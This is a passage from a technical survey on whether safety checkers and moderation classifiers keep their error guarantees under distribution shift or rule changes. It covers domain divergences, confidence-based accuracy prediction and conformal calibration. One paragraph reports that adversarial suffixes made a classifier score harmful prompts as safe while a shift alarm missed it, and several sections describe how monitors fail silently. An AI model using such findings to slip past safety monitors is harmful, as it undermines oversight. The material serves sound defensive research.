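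The early evidence comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006). They trained a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, on 100 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and then ran it on biomedical abstracts. They repeated this with three ways of representing the words:

| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Tagging error on biomedical text |
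|---|---|---|
| The original 3 million features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| A random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, a classifier could separate the two kinds of text with only about 5% error. Structural correspondence learning, which describes words by how often they occur with features common to both fields, lowered both the distance and the tagging error. The random projection gave almost the same small distance but more than doubled the tagging error, because it also discarded most of the information a tagger needs. One sentence in the paper reports that the random projection did better than the original features, but this contradicts the paper's table. A team that chooses the features used to measure distance can always get a small distance by choosing poor ones.

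The proxy also gives no valid upper bound on target error, as Ben-David and colleagues state. The formula would give the true distance only for the best classifier in the class, and finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general. Training may produce a worse one, whose higher error makes the estimated distance too small.

Three representations of one pair of domains are too few to show how well the proxy predicts losses in general. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared twelve measures over 130 combinations of source and target, using the small language model DistilBERT. Proxy A-distance correlated with the loss in performance at 0.48 for part-of-speech tagging, 0.43 for recognising names and 0.54 for judging whether a review is positive. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the distance accounts for 18% to 29% of the variation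 in losses. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares only how often each word occurs, did about as well on the first two tasks and better on reviews, at 0.71.

The relationship also depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) reports correlations between Jensen-Shannon divergence and performance losses for seven tasks. With fine-tuned models, the correlation reached 0.73 for sentiment analysis but was about zero for question answering. For natural language inference, where a model decides whether one text follows from another, it was 0.02 or 0.16, depending on how the loss was measured. Of the seven tasks, natural language inference is the most similar to what a policy-conditioned checker does, since the answer depends on how two texts relate and not on the vocabulary of either.

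### Comparing averages

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does without the extra classifier. It uses a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of any two cases, and compares similarities within and between the two groups:

MMD² = (average k within source) + (average k within target) − 2 × (average k between source and target)

If pairs of source cases have an average similarity of 0.6, pairs of target cases also average 0.6, and pairs with one case from each group average 0.5, then MMD² is 0.2 and MMD is about 0.45. MMD is 0 if cases from different groups are, on average, as similar as cases from the same group. The kernel maps each case to a point in a high-dimensional space, and MMD is the distance between the average source point and the average target point.

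MMD requires choosing a kernel, and there is no way to tell from the unlabelled data which one will track errors. Of the four kernels Kashyap and colleagues tried, the Gaussian had the highest correlation for part-of-speech tagging (0.40) but the lowest for recognising names (0.22). Across all tasks and kernels the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.62, so MMD did not clearly improve on the proxy A-distance.

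### Why the distance between rule texts misleads

When the rule is new and the cases are not, it seems natural to compare the texts of the rules. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, and the usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. The simplest embedding counts how often each word occurs, and it is easy to work out by hand. Take three rules:

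- A: "Block images showing faces"
- B: "Block images not showing faces"
- C: "Block photographs in which a face is visible"

Rules A and B share four words, so their similarity is 4/√(4 × 5), or 0.89, but changing from A to B reverses the label of every image. A and C share only the word "block", so their similarity is 1/√(4 × 8), or 0.18, but changing from A to C reverses no labels. A team that reused its old guarantee whenever the texts were similar would wrongly reuse it for B and needlessly collect new labels for C.

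Neural network embeddings would bring C closer to A, because they reflect what words mean as well as which words occur. They may still leave B close to A, since both rules are about images and faces. Cosine distance was also a poor predictor of performance loss when Kashyap and colleagues applied it to DistilBERT's embeddings of the texts to be classified. The correlations on the three tasks were 0.02, 0.22 and −0.01, and they call the measure unreliable.

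The number of labels a new rule reverses depends on the cases as well as the text, so a better embedding would not solve the problem. The medical exception reverses 30% of the labels on the health website and none on the dating site, but the distance between the two rule texts is the same on both sites with any embedding.

### Predicting accuracy from confidence

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers developed several methods that use the model's own outputs instead of a general distance. They tested these methods mostly on image classifiers, along with some small language models, and none of the models received a policy to apply.

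*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence. Suppose a checker is right on 92% of labelled source cases. The method finds the confidence level that 92% of those cases exceed, say 0.70. If 85% of unlabelled target cases exceed 0.70, the predicted accuracy on the target is 85%. The method assumes that the share of cases above this threshold still matches the checker's accuracy on the target. This threshold is unrelated to the checker's decision threshold, which doesn't change.

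The predictions were often good. For a model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested on naturally different photographs of the same kinds of object, the prediction was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, it was off by 7.1 points, although the other methods compared were off by 11 to 17. Errors were also large when the test data contained new subgroups of a known category, such as dog breeds absent from training, averaging between 7 and 18 points depending on the dataset.

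A prediction error of 7 points is large for a safety checker. When violations are as rare as they were on the health website, a prediction that far off couldn't reveal a checker that misses all of them.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on confidence. It studies a common, inexpensive kind of fixed-taxonomy checker, in which a language model turns a comment into an embedding and a simple linear classifier uses the embedding to decide whether the comment is toxic. To see what happens to the classifier when a developer updates the language model, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and simulated an update by adding random noise to the embeddings of the test comments.

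Without noise, the classifier's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. (AUC is the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Noise with σ below 0.01 lowered the AUC by less than 5%, but from about σ = 0.02 the AUC was close to 0.5. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, while mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so mean confidence overestimated accuracy by 21 points. The classifier gave 72% of its wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8. Alarms that monitor a deployed classifier's scores depend on confidence tracking accuracy.

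Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a shift of about 1° in the direction of the embedding. For the random noise, this seems to be a mistake. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions, so its length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, while the embedding has a length of 1. That turns the embedding by about 31°. By the same calculation, σ = 0.01 turns it by about 17°, which the classifier tolerated well. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but it doesn't show that tiny changes cause the collapse. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of the drift in real updates as an open question.

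They also report that the classifier was confidently wrong more often with embeddings from an instruction-tuned model (42.1%) than with those from a base model (35.2%), and they attribute the difference to alignment training. But the instruction-tuned model has 4 billion parameters and the base model has 0.6 billion, so the difference could come from size.

### Accuracy and agreement on the line

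Another approach looks at many models together. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared the accuracy of each on source and target. After they rescaled both axes, the models often lay almost exactly on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For models trained on ImageNet and tested on a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, the line explained 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996). For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. The line usually lies below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy on the target, but by a predictable amount.

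This doesn't always happen. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models have to decide whether an image contains tumour tissue, which is a yes-or-no task like most rule checks. Among models that were right on 95% of images from the hospitals used in training, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%, so source accuracy barely predicted target accuracy.

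Fitting the line to accuracy requires target labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead measured how often pairs of models give the same answer, which needs no labels, and plotted agreement on the target against agreement on the source. When accuracy lay on a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept, so a poor fit for agreement was a sign that accuracy was not on a line either. A team can thus fit the line to agreement and, if the fit is good, use it to predict target accuracy from source accuracy.

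For example, on CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of a well-known test set of small images, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with 95% accuracy on the original test set, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 is 1.205, so the line predicts 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

A refined version of the method was off by about 2 points or less on seven of the eight datasets where the line held, and by 3.9 on the eighth. On the tissue images and a set of wildlife photographs, where the line didn't hold, it was off by about 5 points. The two lines matched only for neural networks. For linear models and random forests, for instance, the agreement line had a different slope from the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues give no theoretical reason for the match, so the reason to use the method on a new kind of shift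 is that it worked on earlier ones.

### A bound from a trained critic

These methods give estimates, which can be too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aimed for an upper bound. Like the disparity discrepancy, their method holds the checker h fixed. The team trains a second model, the critic h′, to agree with the checker on source cases and disagree with it on target cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

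err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + dis_T(h, h′) − dis_S(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target cases, and the team measures the first three terms on the right on cases it did not use to train the critic. Suppose the checker errs on 4% of source cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of source cases and 17% of target cases. With 10,000 cases on each side and 95% confidence, the last term is 2.7 percentage points, so the bound is 4% + 17% − 5% + 2.7% = 18.7%. The sampling correction for the HΔH-divergence was 34 points in the earlier example, even with a million cases on each side.

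The bound has no λ, so the team can compute every term without target labels. In place of λ, Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the checker's error rises no more from source to target than it would if the critic's answers were the true labels, a rise of 12 points. They point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They defend it by arguing that the true labels, unlike the critic, are not chosen to make the checker look bad. They also limit the critic to linear functions of the checker's internal features or raw output scores, since an unrestricted critic could nearly always find a way to disagree.

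On eleven image datasets, the bound built on internal features held every time. The bound built on output scores held in 99% of cases when the model's training had not deliberately made source and target look alike, but in only 75% when it had, because such training suppresses the differences that a critic uses. Average thresholded confidence was at or above the true error in only 30% of cases without such training, though it is an estimate, not an upper bound. The two bounds were less precise. The one on internal features differed from the true error by 28 percentage points on average and the one on output scores by 15, compared with 7 for average thresholded confidence.

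In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in how Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic. With more than two possible answers, even perfect training may not produce the critic that disagrees most, and the bound is then too low. With a corrected training objective, they found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 tests. The old and new objectives are the same when there are only two answers, so the flaw doesn't affect a checker that only flags or passes. But even with the corrected objective, bounds with a small stated failure probability failed more often than stated.

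### When only the rule changes

All these tests changed the cases but kept the task the same. When the health website adds its medical exception, the task changes while the cases stay the same. For a checker that is given only the image, this raises the error from 4% to at least 26%. The table gives each measure's result for that checker and for one that reads the rule.

| Measure | Needs labels under the new rule? | Checker that sees only the image | Checker that reads the rule |
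|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | No | 0 | 2, even for a paraphrase |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | No | 0 | Above 0, even for a paraphrase |
| Distance between rule texts | No | Depends only on wording | Depends only on wording |
| Average thresholded confidence | No | Predicts 96% accuracy | Changes only if confidence changes |
| Accuracy on the line | Yes | Reacts through the labels | Reacts through the labels |
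| Agreement on the line | No | Predicts 96% accuracy | Changes only if agreement between checkers changes |
| Disagreement-discrepancy bound | No | 4% error plus the sampling term | Anything from about 4% to over 100%, depending on the critic |

When the checker sees only the image, all but two of the methods receive the same data before and after the change. The exceptions are the distance between rule texts and accuracy on the line. Agreement on the line is especially misleading here, because any two checkers agree as often after the change as before, so every pair lies exactly on the diagonal. A close fit is supposed to show that the method's prediction is reliable, but here the fit is perfect and the prediction is at least 22 points too high. Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement-discrepancy bound also fails. The old and new images are the same, so no critic can agree with the checker on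 the old ones and disagree on the new ones. The original domain adaptation bound stayed valid because λ rose, but theirs replaces λ with an assumption that is false here.

Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine a model's target accuracy only if they also determine the correct target labels, so no method that relies on these data alone can work in every case. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound for unseen domains with separate terms for the distance between inputs and the mismatch between labels. Unlabelled cases can be used to estimate the distance but not the mismatch.

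Accuracy on the line does reflect a change of rule, since it uses labels under the new rule, but the correlation between accuracy under the old and new rules may be negative. Suppose that all of a checker's mistakes under the old rule were on the 30% of images whose labels the exception reverses. Under the new rule, those answers become correct and the checker's other answers on these images become wrong. A checker with 4% error under the old rule therefore has 26% under the new one, while a checker with 10% error has 20%. Picking the most accurate checker under the old rule would then mean picking the least accurate one under the new rule. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative, even without a change of rule.

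If the checker takes the rule as input, the measures that compare inputs can be large even when the rule's meaning hasn't changed. A classifier can distinguish old pairs from new ones by the rule's text alone, so the proxy A-distance is 2 for both a reversal and a harmless paraphrase. Similarly, if the checker's internal features reveal which rule is active, the critic can copy the checker under the old rule and flag everything under the new one. As with the HΔH-divergence, this pushes the bound above 100% even for a checker that applies the exception correctly. A critic that is given only the checker's output scores can't do this, but it also can't represent the possibility that the checker has misread the rule.

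Measures that use a checker's outputs can respond properly to a new rule only if the checker does. The checker that ignores everything after "unless" gives the same verdicts with the same confidence when the exception is added, so average thresholded confidence still predicts 96% accuracy. A checker that applies the exception correctly may be less sure about life-drawing classes and other borderline images, in which case the method would rank it below the worse checker. Comparing several checkers wouldn't necessarily help, because checkers that share a misreading agree with each other.

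A simpler way to test a checker that reads rules is to run it on the same images under both rules and measure the share of verdicts that change, which requires no labels. On the health website, a share near zero would reveal the checker that ignores exceptions, as long as the team knows that medical images are common there. A share near 30% would be encouraging, but the checker might have changed its verdict on the wrong images, and the team would need labels under the new rule to find out.

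## Can old calibration data be reweighted for a new rule?

A measured distance can at best warn a team that its old guarantee may no longer hold. Statisticians have also tried to repair the guarantee. Split conformal prediction, which sets a checker's threshold from the scores of known violations, assumes that the next violation's score is equally likely to take any rank among the old scores. That assumption fails if some kinds of violation have become more common since calibration, but the old scores may still be usable if the team gives some of them more weight than others.

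### Weighting old cases by their density ratio

The weights come from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. A case's density ratio w(x) is how much more probable the case is under the target than under the source. Each calibration case counts in proportion to its density ratio, and the new case x gets a weight too. The share of calibration case i is

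w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x) )

The method treats the new case as if the checker had given it the worst possible score, so its share counts toward the total below every calibration score. If the checker should miss at most a fraction α of violations, the threshold is the highest calibration score with a total share of at most α below it. When all weights are equal, this threshold is the same as the ordinary method's.

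Suppose a policy-conditioned checker receives pairs, each made up of one image and one rule. During calibration, two-thirds of the pairs had a rule against nudity and one-third had a rule against weapons. On a new platform these proportions are reversed, but each rule comes with the same kind of images as before. A nudity pair therefore has a density ratio of ½, and a weapons pair has a ratio of 2. The team has only five violations for calibration, so it accepts a miss rate of 40%. The next violation is a weapons pair.

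| Calibration score | Rule | Weight | Share below, equal weights | Share below, density ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Weapons | 2 | 1/6 = 17% | 2/7.5 = 27% |
| 0.4 | Nudity | ½ | 2/6 = 33% | 4/7.5 = 53% |
| 0.5 | Weapons | 2 | 3/6 = 50% | 4.5/7.5 = 60% |
| 0.7 | Nudity | ½ | 4/6 = 67% | 6.5/7.5 = 87% |
| 0.9 | Nudity | ½ | 5/6 = 83% | 7/7.5 = 93% |

The threshold is 0.4 with equal weights. Weighting by density ratios lowers it to 0.2 because this checker tends to give weapons violations lower scores, and those violations are now more common.

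The team can do this with unlabelled pairs from the new platform. Under covariate shift, the density ratio among violations is the ratio among all pairs multiplied by a constant, which cancels because it appears in every weight.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They aimed for prediction intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time and drew test cases from a shifted distribution that they had constructed themselves, so they knew the ratios exactly. Over 5,000 repetitions, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time on average, and weighted ones 90.8%. The weighted results varied more from one repetition to the next because unequal weights waste data. A common measure of the waste is the effective sample size,

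(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the five violations in the table it is 5.5²/8.75, or about 3.5.

### A rule that calibration never included

The theorem behind the method has two conditions, and a new rule can break both. The first is that any case possible under the target must have had a nonzero probability under the source. If the platform replaces its rules with one against visible licence plates, every pair it now sends to the checker had probability zero during calibration, so its density ratio is infinite. The old pairs no longer occur, so their ratios are all 0. The new case's share is therefore 100%, no threshold brings the total down to α, and the checker has to flag everything.

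Rules that were only rare during calibration come close to this. If 300 calibration violations have weights that add up to 300, a new case makes up more than 5% of the total, itself included, once its weight is above about 15.8. Suppose a certain rule appeared in 1% of the calibration pairs and appears in 20% of the new pairs. Each new case with this rule then has a weight of 20, so at α = 5% the checker must flag it, whatever its score.

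Comparing only the images, without the rule, avoids infinite weights but violates the method's other condition, that the correct label for a given input stays the same. When the health website added a medical exception to its ban on exposed genitals, the images did not change, so every density ratio is 1 and the threshold stays where it was. But violations fell from 32% of images to 2%. A checker that misses 5% of the old violations misses 1.6% of all images, and those could all be among the 2% that still break the rule. A checker that meets the old 5% guarantee could therefore miss 80% of violations under the new rule.

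Weights of 0 for medical and educational images and 16 for the other old violations would repair this. But to assign them, someone has to relabel the old violations under the new rule. About 19 of the 300 would keep a nonzero weight, just enough to set a threshold for a 5% miss rate.

*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) extends the weighting to settings where the relation between cases and labels also changes. It combines the reweighted source cases with target cases, which each have a weight of 1.

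### Estimated weights on four safety classifiers

In practice nobody knows the density ratios, so teams estimate them, usually by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, as for the proxy A-distance. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, and g is its estimated probability that a case comes from the target, the estimated ratio is g/(1 − g). This works best when g is often well away from 0 and 1. If the classifier confidently labels every calibration case as source, g is close to 0 for all of them, and so are their weights.

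This happened when Leong (2026) tested the method on four classifiers of harmful prompts in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion, and ShieldGemma has 9 billion. Leong changed the prompts in these tests but kept the rule the same.

Leong first needed an alarm to detect the shift. The alarm measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores and its scores from the start of the stream. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreak prompts from public collections. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without a change. The alarm eventually went off on every shifted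 stream, so the other runs failed because of false alarms. With the shorter window, it detected the shift after about 40 prompts on average.

False alarm rates on unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa, but rose sharply on more varied traffic. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's rate went from 4.3% to 23.4%.

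Leong cautions that these detection rates do not measure lost accuracy. The prompts before the change were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm by scoring the harmful prompts correctly. The alarm can also miss a classifier's failure. In a small test, Leong used 22 harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to make DeBERTa score them as safe. The alarm on DeBERTa missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

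After an alarm, the system reweighted 300 calibration cases with estimated density ratios. The target was prediction sets that contain the correct label 90% of the time. On paraphrased requests, reweighting raised DeBERTa's coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%, but the other three classifiers gained at most 1.5 percentage points. Their internal representations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so with only a few hundred cases, the classifier that estimates the ratios could separate source cases from target cases perfectly. Every calibration weight then fell to 0.1, the lowest value the system allowed. Because equal weights carry no information about the shift, the resulting threshold was nearly the same as without reweighting.

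The effective sample size did not reveal this problem. It was 300 out of 300 because the weights were all the same, although that result normally means that reweighting has wasted no data.

Some of the separation was spurious. Leong randomly split cases from a single source into a pretend source and a pretend target. The classifier, which used Text-Moderation's representations to tell the two apart, was right on 94% of its training cases but did no better than chance on cases outside the training set.

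Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios restored useful weights. On the public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, but Llama Guard's effective sample size was only about 20. With 128 dimensions, the weights of both models collapsed again.

The regained coverage is weak evidence that reweighting works. All the calibration cases were harmless and all the cases after the shift were harmful, so more than the wording of the prompts had changed. Leong also did not record how often the prediction sets contained both labels. Such a set always includes the correct label, but it doesn't help decide whether to block a prompt. And the system always gave the new case a weight of 1 instead of its density ratio, so Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, as Leong acknowledges.

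With a new rule, the separation would be real, because the rule's text differs. Compression might blur the difference and make the weights finite, but the threshold would be justified only if the correct label did not depend on anything the compression removed. If it removed the word "unless", that condition would fail for every medical image on the health website.

### Allowing for a shift of limited size

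Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do without density ratios. The team chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for example lower weights for older cases. If the cases are independent, the miss rate is at most

α + Σ wᵢ (2dᵢ − dᵢ²) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced violation i and the one that produces the next violation.

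Suppose that 200 violations are recent, with a distance of 1%, and 800 are older, with a distance of 10%. With equal weights, the bound is α plus 15.6 percentage points. If the older violations get a weight of 0.1, the addition is 6.8 points, and if the team leaves them out it is 2.0. (When all calibration cases come from a single distribution, the simpler bound α + ε is tighter.)

Unlike density ratios, this bound allows the labelling to change as well as the cases. Its penalty is zero if the data turn out to be exchangeable. But how well the weights work depends on the team's guess about the distances, and for a new rule every distance between pairs is 100%. With 300 equally weighted violations, the bound is then α plus 99.7 points. Setting all the weights to zero removes the penalty but also discards the calibration data, so the checker flags everything. A sharper version of the bound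 counts only differences in the checker's scores, but measuring those differences still requires labelled violations of the new rule.

A team can also decide beforehand how large a shift its threshold should withstand. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a method by Cauchois and co-authors that finds a cautious threshold valid for every target within a chosen f-divergence of the source. The calculation is simple for total variation, one of the f-divergences. To keep the miss rate below 5% for every target within a total variation distance of 3%, the team calibrates for 2%. With 300 violations, that means using the sixth-lowest score instead of the fifteenth-lowest. To withstand a distance of 5% or more, the checker has to flag everything. The old data can't help the team choose the distance, because they contain no information about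 the size of the shift to come.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, measured how much certification depends on knowing the density ratios. They studied systems that must answer at least a set share of cases automatically and keep the errors among those answers below a limit. If only an upper limit on the ratios is known, no procedure can reliably certify in general that a system meets these requirements, even with unlimited data. A certificate that used the true ratios succeeded in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings and never certified a system that violated the requirements. A certificate that estimated the ratios, under a strong assumption about the form of the shift, succeeded in 8, and one that guarded against every permitted shift succeeded in none.

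Weighted conformal prediction broke the limits by a statistically significant margin in 40 of the settings, although it is not designed to guarantee a minimum share of answers. In a test with real data, Liu, Qiao and colleagues moved a question-answering system from one collection of articles to another, and their procedure did not certify the system.

### Updating the threshold from new labels

If a shift is unknown and can be arbitrarily large, extensions of this kind no longer apply, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. What remains is to learn from mistakes during use. In adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès proposed, the team keeps adjusting the error level for which it sets the threshold. After violation number t, the level αₜ becomes

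αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ (α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the checker missed the violation and 0 if it caught it, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α at 5% and γ at 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points and each catch raises it by 0.025. Whenever the level is below zero, the checker flags everything.

The resulting guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. The level cannot fall below −γ, because once it drops below zero the checker flags everything, misses nothing, and the level rises again. If the level starts at 5%, the checker misses at most 0.05T + 11 of the first T violations. For the first 1,000 violations, that is at most 61 misses, or 6.1%. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of how much share prices would fluctuate. It kept its error rate near the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed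 badly for shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

However, the guarantee only covers an average, so a poor checker can meet it without being useful. Suppose a checker gives every violation of a new rule a lower score than any violation in its old calibration set, and the team keeps using that set. The checker misses the first 11 violations. The level is then below zero, so the checker flags everything until the level climbs back, misses one more violation, and starts flagging everything again. In the long run it misses 5% of violations, as guaranteed, but it catches the other 95% only by flagging everything.

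The method also needs the correct label after every decision, including decisions to let a case pass. Many platforms review only the cases the checker flags, so their reviewers find only violations that it caught. This means errₜ is always 0 and the level keeps rising. After 200 caught violations, the level has gone from 5% to 10%, and the checker has become more lenient without anyone checking for missed violations. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) improves on the original method by adapting to changes in the size of the shift, but it learns from the same labels.

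Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, argue that a long-run average is the wrong guarantee for many users. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of its assistant's released answers to be faulty. A burst of errors in the first week breaks the contract even if later weeks bring the average back down. Their method runs a statistical test for each possible threshold and releases answers only at thresholds that have passed. Under their assumptions, including limits on how fast the error rates drift, the resulting bound holds at every moment with a stated probability. The bound starts somewhat above 5% and tightens as the method releases more answers.

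The method relies on an automatic verifier, such as a program that checks drug doses, to decide whether an answer is faulty. A team with a reliable verifier for its new rule would hardly need to certify a checker, because it could use the verifier instead.

Using a guard model as the verifier makes the certificate circular. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the risk of text written by a language model, but defines that risk by the guard model's own score. If the guard misclassifies violations of a new rule as safe, they don't count toward the risk, so the bound can hold even if the text breaks the rule all the time.

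### Certified language models on unfamiliar data

Some systems can decline to decide and pass a case to a human reviewer. This helps, but Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit on how many cases the system must pass on. Let μ be the system's error rate if it decides every case, and α the highest acceptable error rate among the cases it does decide. If it decides a share p of cases, its errors on those amount to at most αp of all cases. On the rest it could be wrong every time, which adds at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and the share it passes on is

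1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

A checker that couldn't detect the health website's new exception would err on at least 26% of images. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the site would have to send at least 22% of images to reviewers, even if the checker would have been wrong about every image sent. Reweighting old data or choosing a better threshold cannot lower these minimums. A team can calculate them before attempting certification, but only if it has enough labels under the new rule to estimate μ.

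Kotte also tested systems that were moved to new data. The tasks were finding names in text and answering factual questions, and the target was an error rate of 10%. In 16 transfers from one dataset to another, the models' error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%, so meeting the target would have required declining at least 33% to 82% of cases. With a threshold fixed on the old data, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 transfers. Adaptive conformal inference did no better with any of seven step sizes. It received feedback only on the answers the system gave, and Kotte proves that with such feedback no method that ever answers can guarantee the target under arbitrary shifts. A monitor that received the correct answer for every case, including declined ones, never exceeded the target.

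Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, had less severe failures, partly because their tests included milder shifts. They studied language models that choose from a list of options, as a model does when it checks a document against a rule. They certified thresholds on familiar tasks, again for an error rate of 10%, and then changed the subject, the frequency of the correct options or the options themselves. With two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, the results over 27 tests per model depended on how the system measured its uncertainty:

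| How the system decided when to answer | Tests above the 10% target, 0.6B model | Tests above the 10% target, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold on a learned uncertainty score | 5 | 3 |
| Certified threshold on the highest option probability | 15 | 5 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 | 9 |

The learned score combines several signs of doubt, such as the gap between the two most likely options. With a stricter target of 5%, thresholds certified on the familiar tasks alone led the systems to decline nearly all of the shifted cases, so their almost perfect record was based on too few answers to mean much. Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some lists, so every possible answer was wrong. Their full system still answered about 60% of these cases. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts absent from the calibration data, and instead report how often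 the systems failed.

A guarantee can also fail while a model is still fairly accurate. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) trained and calibrated six language models to sort network traffic into normal traffic and four kinds of attack, then tested them on a different dataset with the same five categories. Li also ran the experiment with the two datasets swapped. The prediction sets should have missed the correct category at most 10% of the time, but they missed it every time, for all six models and in both directions. Two of the models still ranked the correct category first in over 77% of cases in one direction. The thresholds were too high for the new traffic because they had been set on familiar traffic, which the models were almost certain about. One model's threshold for including a category was a probability of 98.8%, but on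 the new traffic the model never gave the correct category more than 86.6%.

Between 96% and 100% of these prediction sets were empty. An empty set always leaves out the correct label, so under exchangeability the share of empty sets can't exceed the target error rate. A team could therefore have noticed the failure without any labels.

A checker that flags or passes cases can give the same warning. The team sets one threshold from violations and another from compliant cases. If the checker separated the two groups well during calibration, few old scores fell between the thresholds. Many new scores there suggest that the old guarantee no longer holds. The warning depends on the scores changing, so it would not reveal that a checker ignores the health website's new exception.

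## Does the guarantee hold for rules drawn from the same source?

Reweighting old cases fails for a new rule because pairs with that rule had probability zero during calibration. But if a moderation team writes its twenty-first rule in the same way as the first twenty, the checker's record on those twenty is some evidence of how it will do on the new one.

The two-level model first draws a rule r from a distribution Q over rules, then draws cases from the distribution that belongs to r. The K old rules and the new one are all draws from Q. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) describes a study that samples classrooms in a city, then children within each classroom, and must make predictions for a child in a new classroom. The new classroom has to come from the same city but doesn't have to be in the data already. The methods compare classrooms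 with classrooms. Here, rules take the place of classrooms, so the methods compare rules with rules.

### The chance that the next rule is the worst so far

Suppose a team has frozen a policy-conditioned checker and tested it on K rules that played no part in its training, using 300 violations of each. It then tests a new rule on 300 violations as well. If all K + 1 rules are exchangeable, the new one has a strictly higher measured miss rate than all the old ones with probability at most

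1 / (K + 1)

The proof relies on exchangeability, which gives each of the K + 1 rules the same probability of having a miss rate strictly higher than all the others. At most one rule can have such a miss rate, so these K + 1 equal probabilities add up to at most 1, and each is at most 1/(K + 1).

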